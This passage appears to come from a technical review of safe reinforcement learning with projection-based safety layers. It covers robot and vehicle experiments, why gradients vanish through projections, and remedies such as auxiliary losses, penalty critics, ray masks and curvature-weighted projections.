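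Another constraint keeps the car from sliding or spinning by limiting a combination of its turning rate and *sideslip angle*, the angle between the directions the car points and moves. A barrier condition with gain $\alpha$ controls how quickly the car may approach this limit.

The network can set $\alpha$ and $\rho$ at each step, so it could keep a larger reserve on a slippery road. But in the reference configuration, the output layer that sets these values stayed fixed during training, so the experiments don't show whether learning them helps.

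The network learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. It first copied 181 successful drives by a model predictive controller at 30 to 60 km/h. Further training penalised slack and any steering riskier than the controller's. The table gives the average distance from the intended path and the largest sideslip angle in simulated tests. LQR is a standard linear controller without constraints.

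| Test | LQR | Model predictive control | Network with safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paths | 3.4 cm; 1.2° | 3.6 cm; 1.1° | 2.0 cm; 2.0° |
| 65–80 km/h | 4.0 cm; 2.4° | 5.1 cm; 1.9° | 4.4 cm; 5.0° |
| Slippery roads | 3.6 cm; 1.9° | 4.5 cm; 1.1° | 2.3 cm; 2.7° |

The new controller usually followed the path more closely but slid more. In emergency lane changes at 80 to 90 km/h, its largest deviation was 34 cm, against 46 cm for a network without the layer. Adding the layer without joint training raised the deviation to 1.87 metres. The car failed to complete the manoeuvres with a fixed, non-differentiable filter.

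These results show better steering but not clearly greater safety. In the emergency tests, the largest sideslip angle was 8.6° with the full system and 8.0° with the network alone. In a sharp turn on a slippery road, the car also briefly exceeded the limit on sliding and turning. Xiong and colleagues say the slack, the simplified car model and the assumption of perfectly known states rule out a strict guarantee.

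### Trials on real robots

Muraccioli and colleagues' filter removed all violations in simulation and most of them on hardware. The hardware tests used a Unitree H1 humanoid whose walking policy had already learned to respect several limits. In runs of about a minute, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second.

Almost all the improvement came from torque limits, which restrict the action directly. Torque violations fell from 8.97 per second to zero, while joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80. A second version of the filter, designed to preserve the policy's intended accelerations instead of its torques, increased speed violations to 1.32. Keeping speeds within limits requires an accurate model, and the manufacturer's figure for the robot's mass was off by more than 8 kg, which the researchers corrected only approximately. They also suspect that their estimate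 of outside forces lags when a foot hits the ground.

Their proof allows for such violations. If the real acceleration differs from the planned one by at most $\bar\delta$, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most $\bar\delta/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the gain in the barrier condition. With $\bar\delta = 2$ rad/s² and $\lambda = 20$ per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s. The proof applies only while the projection is feasible.

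In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a small quadrotor and a predictive safety filter that plans ten steps ahead. They flew five controllers five times each along a figure of eight that was wider than the permitted area. The best controller trained with the filter scored 316 out of a possible 375 for following the path, compared with 264 for one trained without the filter or any penalty for violations. The paper reports violation rates from simulation but gives no violation count for the real flights.

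The filter's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the real flights. It requires a bound on the model's prediction error, but the bound used was 0.0515, and the largest measured error was 0.1267. The lower value, the average error plus three standard deviations, was chosen because the data contained many outliers. Slack was also added to the state limits, which made the real flights possible, according to the paper.

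Two studies of wheeled robots report no collisions in ten trials each. In *VertexCBF* (2026), pedestrians deliberately stepped into the robot's path. The robot sometimes violated its barrier condition slightly, which the paper attributes to differences between the model and the real robot, such as tyre slip and delayed sensing. The paper rules out infeasibility as a cause because the problem included slack. But slack makes any such problem feasible, so this doesn't show that the problem would have had a solution without it.

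The robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) drove through ten random arrangements of obstacles. It sometimes left the predicted safe set, and the guarantee no longer applied outside that set. It still avoided collisions because the designers had enlarged the obstacles in its model, which left some space between the robot and the real obstacles.

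Zhang, Singh and colleagues also ran their controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot regained its balance after a light push, and after a strong push it fell away from boxes standing in for a person. They present this as a demonstration and report no failure rate.

Ten collision-free trials are weak evidence that collisions are rare. If the trials are independent, a robot with a 26% chance of colliding in each trial still has about a 5% chance of completing all ten without a collision. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a collision.

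## Does training through the projection help or hinder learning?

Even when the model is accurate and a safe action always exists, action aliasing can hide information that the network needs. For example, under the constraint $u_1 + u_2 \le 2$, the raw actions $(2,1)$ and $(2.5,1.5)$ both become $(1.5,0.5)$, so the learner gets no signal that $(2,1)$ was closer to being safe.

On a flat part of the boundary, all the unsafe raw actions on the same line perpendicular to the boundary project to the same action. At a corner, all the raw actions in a wedge project to the corner itself. For example, if we add the constraint $u_2 \ge 0$, both $(4,-1)$ and $(3,0.5)$ project to $(2,0)$, although they lie in different directions from it.

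### How learning gets stuck

Suppose that in some state the expected return is

$$Q(u) = -(u_1-1)^2 - (u_2-0.5)^2 ,$$

so the best action is $(1,0.5)$, which is safe. A deterministic policy proposes $(2,1)$, and the controller executes $(1.5,0.5)$. There the critic's gradient is $(-1,0)$. With the projection in the policy, the Jacobian of the projection turns this into $(-0.5,0.5)$, which moves the raw action parallel to the boundary. Training continues until the raw action is $(1.75,1.25)$ and the projected action is $(1.25,0.75)$. The critic's gradient is then $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and points straight into the safe set, but the Jacobian removes exactly that direction. The gradient that reaches the network is zero, and learning stops short of the best action.

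This is the *zero-gradient problem*. It does no harm if the best action lies beyond a single flat boundary, because the best safe action is then on the boundary and the network only has to find the right place along it. But at a corner, the Jacobian can be zero in every direction. The network then stops learning in that state, even if a better action lies further along one of the edges.

When the projection is part of the environment, the gradient doesn't pass through the Jacobian. The critic instead learns the value of each raw action, including the effect of the correction. An accurate critic therefore assigns the same value to $(2,1)$, $(2.5,1.5)$ and every other raw action on that line. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *flat-lining critic*. An exact critic would learn $Q(P_C(\hat u))$, whose slope, by the chain rule, is the same product of Jacobian and gradient as before. With exact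 critics, the two versions would therefore get stuck in the same places.

A critic's errors can help learning. A neural network that estimates values from limited data usually has some slope where the true value function is flat, and that slope may move the raw action back towards the safe set. But when the projection is part of the policy, its Jacobian removes the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary, regardless of the critic's accuracy.

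Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both effects with a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions and then adjusted a single action for 50 gradient steps. Without a projection, the action reached the best safe action. With the projection in the environment, it stayed outside the safe set, and its projection also missed that action. With the projection in the policy, it did not improve in the perpendicular direction. In a similar test on a navigation task, the action got stuck at a corner.

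### Unbiased gradients

Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that when a projection follows the network, the correct gradient for a deterministic policy includes the projection's Jacobian. Leaving the Jacobian out generally makes the gradient estimate biased, meaning wrong even on average. In the example, the network would receive $(-1,0)$ instead of $(-0.5,0.5)$.

The bias can be useful. At the point where training got stuck, leaving out the Jacobian would give $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and lead the raw action to the optimum. But the same weights determine the actions in many states, so a wrong gradient from one state can outweigh correct ones from others, and a step along the biased estimate may lower the return.

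Their formula also covers curved boundaries, where the gradient along the boundary shrinks too. If the safe set is a circle of radius 1 and the raw action is at distance 2 from the centre, moving the raw action sideways by 0.1 moves the projected action by only about 0.05. The network therefore learns more slowly when the raw action is further from the safe set.

Projection also creates a difficulty for stochastic policies. Suppose the limit is $u \le 2$ and the network draws raw actions from a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. About 69% of the draws exceed the limit, and projection maps all of these to exactly 2. The projected actions therefore have no ordinary probability density at 2, but the usual policy gradient requires the logarithm of that density.

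Gros and colleagues prove that the following formula avoids the problem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,u^\star)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat u \mid x)\big].$$

The advantage $A$, which is how much better than average an action turned out, is computed for the projected action $u^\star$, while the probability is computed for the raw action $\hat u$. The proof replaces the projection with a smooth approximation that maps every raw action to a different safe one, so that the safe actions have a density. Changing variables from raw to safe actions adds a factor to this density, but the factor doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The result follows as the approximation approaches the true projection.

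The formula makes sense because the weights influence only the draw, not what happens afterwards. Suppose the network draws 4, the controller executes 2, and the outcome is better than average. The network should then make draws near 4 more likely. Using the probability of 2 instead would lower the mean from 2.5 towards 2, as if the network had drawn 2. OptLayer made this substitution in its strategy of learning only from projected actions, which was unsuccessful.

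A stochastic policy can also escape aliasing because its actions are drawn at random. If the best action in the example is 1, the 31% of draws that fall below the limit mostly have better outcomes than 2, so the mean moves down. This works only while some draws fall in the safe set. If the mean were 6, only about 3 in 100,000 would, and nearly every draw would have the same outcome.

### When the two versions are equivalent

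Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. In both cases, the network proposes a raw action, the projection corrects it, and the system responds. Every safe policy is also available as a raw policy, because the projection leaves safe actions unchanged. The theorem assumes that the set of safe actions is convex and never empty, and it does not cover whether training finds the best policy.

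A stronger result applies to stochastic policies whose critic estimates only the value of a state, $V(x)$. Such algorithms estimate the advantage from quantities like

$$r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t),$$

which contain no action at all. Both versions therefore compute the same advantages from the same data, and with the formula of Gros and colleagues they also make the same update to the weights. If they start from the same weights and use the same random draws, they remain identical throughout training. No gradient passes through the projection in either version, so a differentiable layer has no benefit here.

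The equivalence described by Markgraf and colleagues doesn't contradict the ablation of PROF, in which passing gradients through the projection reduced heating demand, because PROF uses the layer differently. In PROF, Chen and colleagues first project the mean of the policy's normal distribution, then sample an action around the projected mean and project that action too. The gradient passes through the first projection. Markgraf and colleagues mention this variant but leave it out of their analysis, along with PPO, the algorithm that trained PROF's building controller.

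For deterministic policies, the two versions differ because the critic estimates the value of an action. When the projection is part of the policy, the critic learns only about safe actions, and its gradient reaches the network through the projection's Jacobian. The critic must also learn about unsafe raw actions if the projection is part of the environment.

### Three remedies and what they change

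All three common remedies make the training objective depend on the size of the correction, but they change different parts of the objective.

With the projection in the environment, designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert \hat u - u^\star \rVert^2 ,$$

where $w$ is a chosen weight. Values of raw actions now fall with distance from the safe set, so an accurate critic is no longer flat there. Because the penalty is part of the return, the learner also avoids actions that lead to corrections later. Suppose that a safe action earns 1 more than the alternative but leads to a state where the network's next proposal is 2 away from the safe set. With $w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the later penalty is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1.8$ now, so the learner will prefer the alternative.

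A reward penalty doesn't repair the Jacobian when the projection is in the policy. Chen and colleagues examined how gradients behave in their projection layer and recommended an *auxiliary loss* instead. It adds a weight times the squared distance $\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \hat\pi_\theta(x)\rVert^2$ between the projected output $\pi_\theta$ and the raw output $\hat\pi_\theta$ to the objective that the network minimises. Its gradient reaches the raw output directly and doesn't depend on a critic.

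In the example where learning got stuck, this loss pulls the raw action from $(1.75,1.25)$ towards $(1.25,0.75)$. The pull weakens as the raw action approaches the boundary of the safe set and is zero inside the set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore say that the loss can bring an unsafe raw action to the boundary but not into the interior. The loss also depends only on the current step. In the example with the later penalty of 1.8, it would correct the raw action in the later state without discouraging the earlier action that led there.

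Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* to add this foresight. It is an extra network that estimates the discounted sum of future penalties,

$$Q_{\text{pen}}(x,\hat u) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, w\,\lVert \hat u_{t+k} - u^\star_{t+k}\rVert^2\Big],$$

starting from raw action $\hat u$ in state $x$. The gradient of the expected reward still passes through the projection, while the gradient of the penalty bypasses it. This matches the reward penalty closely, but keeps the two critics separate. In one single-state illustration, it brought the raw action into the interior of the safe set, while the auxiliary loss stopped at the boundary. In another, where the best safe action was itself on the boundary, the remedies had much the same effect.

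According to Markgraf and colleagues, the auxiliary loss aims at a different optimal value from the reward penalty. The difference depends on what the network can represent. An unrestricted deterministic policy could propose the projected action in every state and earn the same reward without any penalty, so none of the three remedies would lower the best achievable return. They do change the values of the imperfect policies that training passes through. A stochastic policy is also at a lasting disadvantage, because some actions sampled near the boundary always fall outside it, and avoiding them means keeping the mean further inside than the constraint requires.

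### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the versions on four simulated tasks:

- balancing a pendulum
- stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane
- steering a point-shaped robot to a goal around three obstacles, at least one of which always blocks the direct path
- running the battery and heat pump of the household described earlier

They trained deterministic policies with the TD3 algorithm and stochastic ones with A2C, whose critic estimates only state values. Each setting had seven training runs. For each remedy, they tried four weights between 0.1 and 2.

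The table gives the average return with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the weight with the highest average return. The last column gives the plain version's computing time with the projection in the policy, as a multiple of its time with the projection in the environment.

| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, auxiliary loss | In policy, penalty critic | Time |
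|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

Without a remedy, putting the projection in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks. Several of the training runs with the projection in the policy never converged, while those with it in the environment all converged. This fits the argument that an imperfect critic reduces the effect of aliasing but the projection's Jacobian doesn't.

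Adding either a penalty critic or an auxiliary loss to the policy version changed the order. In statistical tests, at least one of these two improved versions always matched or beat the environment version with a reward penalty. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the household task, where good actions often lie inside the safe set. The auxiliary loss did better on navigation, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set.

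These comparisons slightly favour the remedies, because each had four chances to do well and the plain versions had one. The runs also varied widely, with standard deviations on navigation of around 20, nearly as large as some of the averages.

The reward penalty was the most sensitive to the choice of weight. On the pendulum, raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered the average return from −13.2 to −45.5, while the return with the auxiliary loss stayed between −8.1 and −8.8. In the household task, a penalty weight of 1 or more eliminated corrections, but the return was worse than without a penalty, so a network that needs fewer corrections is not necessarily a better controller.

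With A2C, the two plain versions gave identical results, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, both had an average return of −177. The reward penalty raised this to −25 at its best weight, and the auxiliary loss, applied to the mean of the policy, raised it to −7. The pendulum's action has only one component, so once the raw action is far outside the limits, there is no direction along the boundary to learn from.

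On navigation, every remedy made A2C worse. The plain version averaged −19.5, better than any version of TD3, and a penalty weight of 2 lowered that average to −56. The average number of corrections also rose from 57 to 100, although the penalty was meant to reduce it.

Putting the projection in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, mainly because cvxpylayers computed the Jacobians. The factor was smallest for navigation, where the layer only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. In the other tasks it has to check that every state the system might reach next lies in a safe set, which adds many variables. Markgraf and colleagues expect newer layers such as FSNet and Πnet to reduce the difference. For now they call the plain environment version a strong baseline, especially where a penalty is hard to tune.

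The 2023 benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues had similar results. It compared existing algorithms and new variants on several robot control tasks with different kinds of action constraints, and a straightforward baseline did surprisingly well. The benchmark covered deterministic policies and fixed constraints. Markgraf and colleagues added stochastic policies and state-dependent constraints, and explained the differences.

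### Pulling actions towards the centre

Another way to deal with the zero gradient is to use a correction that doesn't cause it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares projection with a *ray mask*, which pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set so that the whole range of possible actions fits inside it. If possible actions run from −4 to 4 and safe ones from −2 to 2, the ray mask halves every action, so 3 becomes 1.5 and 4 becomes 2. Different raw actions remain different, and the gradient shrinks by half instead of disappearing. The paper proves that the ray mask's Jacobian removes no direction from the gradient, except at points where the derivative doesn't exist and in a tiny region around the centre.

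The drawback is that the ray mask also changes safe actions. In the example, 1 becomes 0.5. A *hyperbolic* version changes them less by using the function

$$u = 2\,\frac{\tanh(\hat u/2)}{\tanh 2}$$

for this range. It turns 1 into 0.96 and 3 into 1.88. But near the raw action 3, its slope is only 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the linear version. The closer a smooth correction comes to a projection, the weaker its gradient outside the safe set becomes.

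The study tested these corrections with SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates the reward through the simulator over a short stretch of steps and uses a critic to estimate the return from later steps. A missing direction in the Jacobian therefore affects training directly. The table gives the average return over ten runs, excluding failed runs, with the number of failures in brackets.

| Task | No correction | Projection | Linear ray mask |
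|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −8 (1) | −8 (2) | −8 (0) |
| Quadrotor | −157 (0) | −333 (0) | −251 (0) |
| Household energy | −114,164 (1) | −89,167 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

The ray mask did better than projection on the two harder tasks. On the pendulum, the failed runs with projection had lost their gradient completely. Adding the auxiliary loss of Chen and colleagues made the projected policies perform as well as uncorrected training and reduced the failed pendulum runs from two to one. The hyperbolic ray mask with the same loss performed best on the quadrotor and had no failed runs on any task.

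Whether the ray mask outperformed projection depended on the learning algorithm, so results from one algorithm do not reliably predict results from another. In the household task, PPO's average return was −339,006 with the ray mask, far worse than its −2,293 with projection. Soft actor-critic, which had done very badly with projection, reached −1,843 with the ray mask.

The study also tried keeping the ray mask but replacing its Jacobian with the identity matrix, so the gradient passes through unchanged. This closed the gap to uncorrected training on the quadrotor, where the best action is mostly safe. But if the best action is unsafe, training converges to the point where the line from the centre to that action leaves the safe set, which may not be the best safe action. In all, five of the 30 runs with this method failed.

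A ray mask also needs a centre. When the safe actions follow from limits on the next state, the centre isn't known in advance, so the layer has to estimate it at every step. Estimating it made training on the pendulum 7.5 to 10 times slower than training without a correction, about twice the slowdown of a projection. An estimate that takes less computation and leaves safe actions unchanged lowered the quadrotor's return from −251 to −432. The study concludes that a smooth correction matters more for learning than intervening rarely.

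### Softening the projection during training

For raw action $\hat u$, the softened projection that *SAGE* uses to train its three carriers minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert u - \hat u\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\sum_j v_j(u)^2 ,$$

where $v_j(u)$ is the distance by which $u$ violates constraint $j$ and $\kappa$ is a weight. With one constraint, it removes a fraction $\kappa/(1+\kappa)$ of the violation and leaves a fraction $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the perpendicular gradient. With $\kappa = 4$, the raw action $(2,1)$ becomes $(1.6,0.6)$ instead of $(1.5,0.5)$, and a fifth of the gradient remains. The method raises $\kappa$ during training, so the network first gets a strong signal and later a more faithful one.

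The policy samples an action from a distribution centred on the softened action, and the exact projection corrects this sample before the robots carry it out. Training uses the probability of the sampled action and the reward from the executed one, in line with the formula of Gros and colleagues.

Li and colleagues found that softening roughly halved the share of raw actions that broke a constraint, from 24.2% to 12.4%, and reduced the average size of the correction by 85%. The improvement was smaller when they ran the learned policies without the training aids, as in deployment. The violation rate then fell from 29% to 21% and the average correction from 0.21 to 0.13, so the network had learned part of the constraint but still depended on the projection.

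Besides the softened gradient, another component of *SAGE* may have contributed to the higher success rate. It brings the three carriers' separate updates closer to an update for the whole team. That component alone raised success to 66.9%, almost as high as softening alone did. Together they reached 71.0%, with 0.5 collision steps per thousand, but the load still fell more often than without a safety filter (20.8% compared with 16.0%). The experiment shows that softening helped, but not how much of the benefit comes from avoiding the zero gradient, because Li and colleagues did not report results for a version that differentiates through the exact projection.

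### Choosing a better safe action

The nearest safe action is not always the best one. Suppose the return is

$$Q(u) = -(u_1-2)^2 - 4(u_2-1)^2 ,$$

so the best action without a constraint is $(2,1)$, and mistakes in the second component cost four times as much. Under $u_1+u_2 \le 2$, the projection gives $(1.5,0.5)$, with a value of −1.25. The best safe action is $(1.2,0.8)$, with a value of −0.8.

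Gros and colleagues pointed out this loss for Q-learning, a method that learns $Q$ and then picks the action with the highest value. They propose searching directly among the safe actions for the one with the highest value. But when $Q$ is a neural network, this search is generally not convex and can take too long for real-time control.

Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, offer a compromise. They keep the projection but measure distance according to how sharply the value falls in each direction:

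$$u_W = \underset{u\in C}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;(u-\hat u)^\top W (u-\hat u), \qquad W = -\nabla_u^2 Q(x,\hat u).$$

The matrix $W$ contains the negated second derivatives of $Q$ at the raw action. In the example, its diagonal entries are 2 and 8, so the weighted projection penalizes changes to the second component more and gives exactly $(1.2,0.8)$. The constraints are unchanged, so the result is as safe as before. The problem stays convex if $C$ is convex and $W$ has only positive eigenvalues.

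The answer is exactly optimal when $Q$ is quadratic and the raw action is its maximum. Otherwise, Lin and Xu prove that the loss compared with the best safe action is at most

$$\frac{L_2 D^3}{3\mu^3},$$

where $L_2$ limits how fast the curvature changes, $\mu^2$ is the smallest curvature in any direction, and $D$ bounds the weighted distance from the raw action. For $L_2 = 0.3$ and $D = \mu = 1$, the loss is at most 0.1. The bound grows quickly if the correction is large or $Q$ is nearly flat in some direction. An error in the learned curvature adds a further term. Because ordinary neural critics need not satisfy these assumptions, the method fits a specially structured function to recorded data and penalises it for having the wrong curvature.

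In a simulated quadrotor flight around obstacles, both projections avoided collisions. The weighted one followed the path more closely near the obstacles and took a similar time to compute. The raw actions came from a model predictive controller, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The safety condition included slack, so the test doesn't show that the projections strictly satisfy the constraints.

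The weighted projection corrects a finished policy but doesn't solve action aliasing. In the example, it maps both $(2,1)$ and $(2.4,1.1)$ to $(1.2,0.8)$, so one direction still has no gradient, although it is a different direction than before. A policy that trains with the ordinary projection may not need the weighting. Starting from $(2,1)$, the gradient through that projection moves the raw action to $(1.7,1.3)$, whose nearest safe action is also $(1.2,0.8)$.
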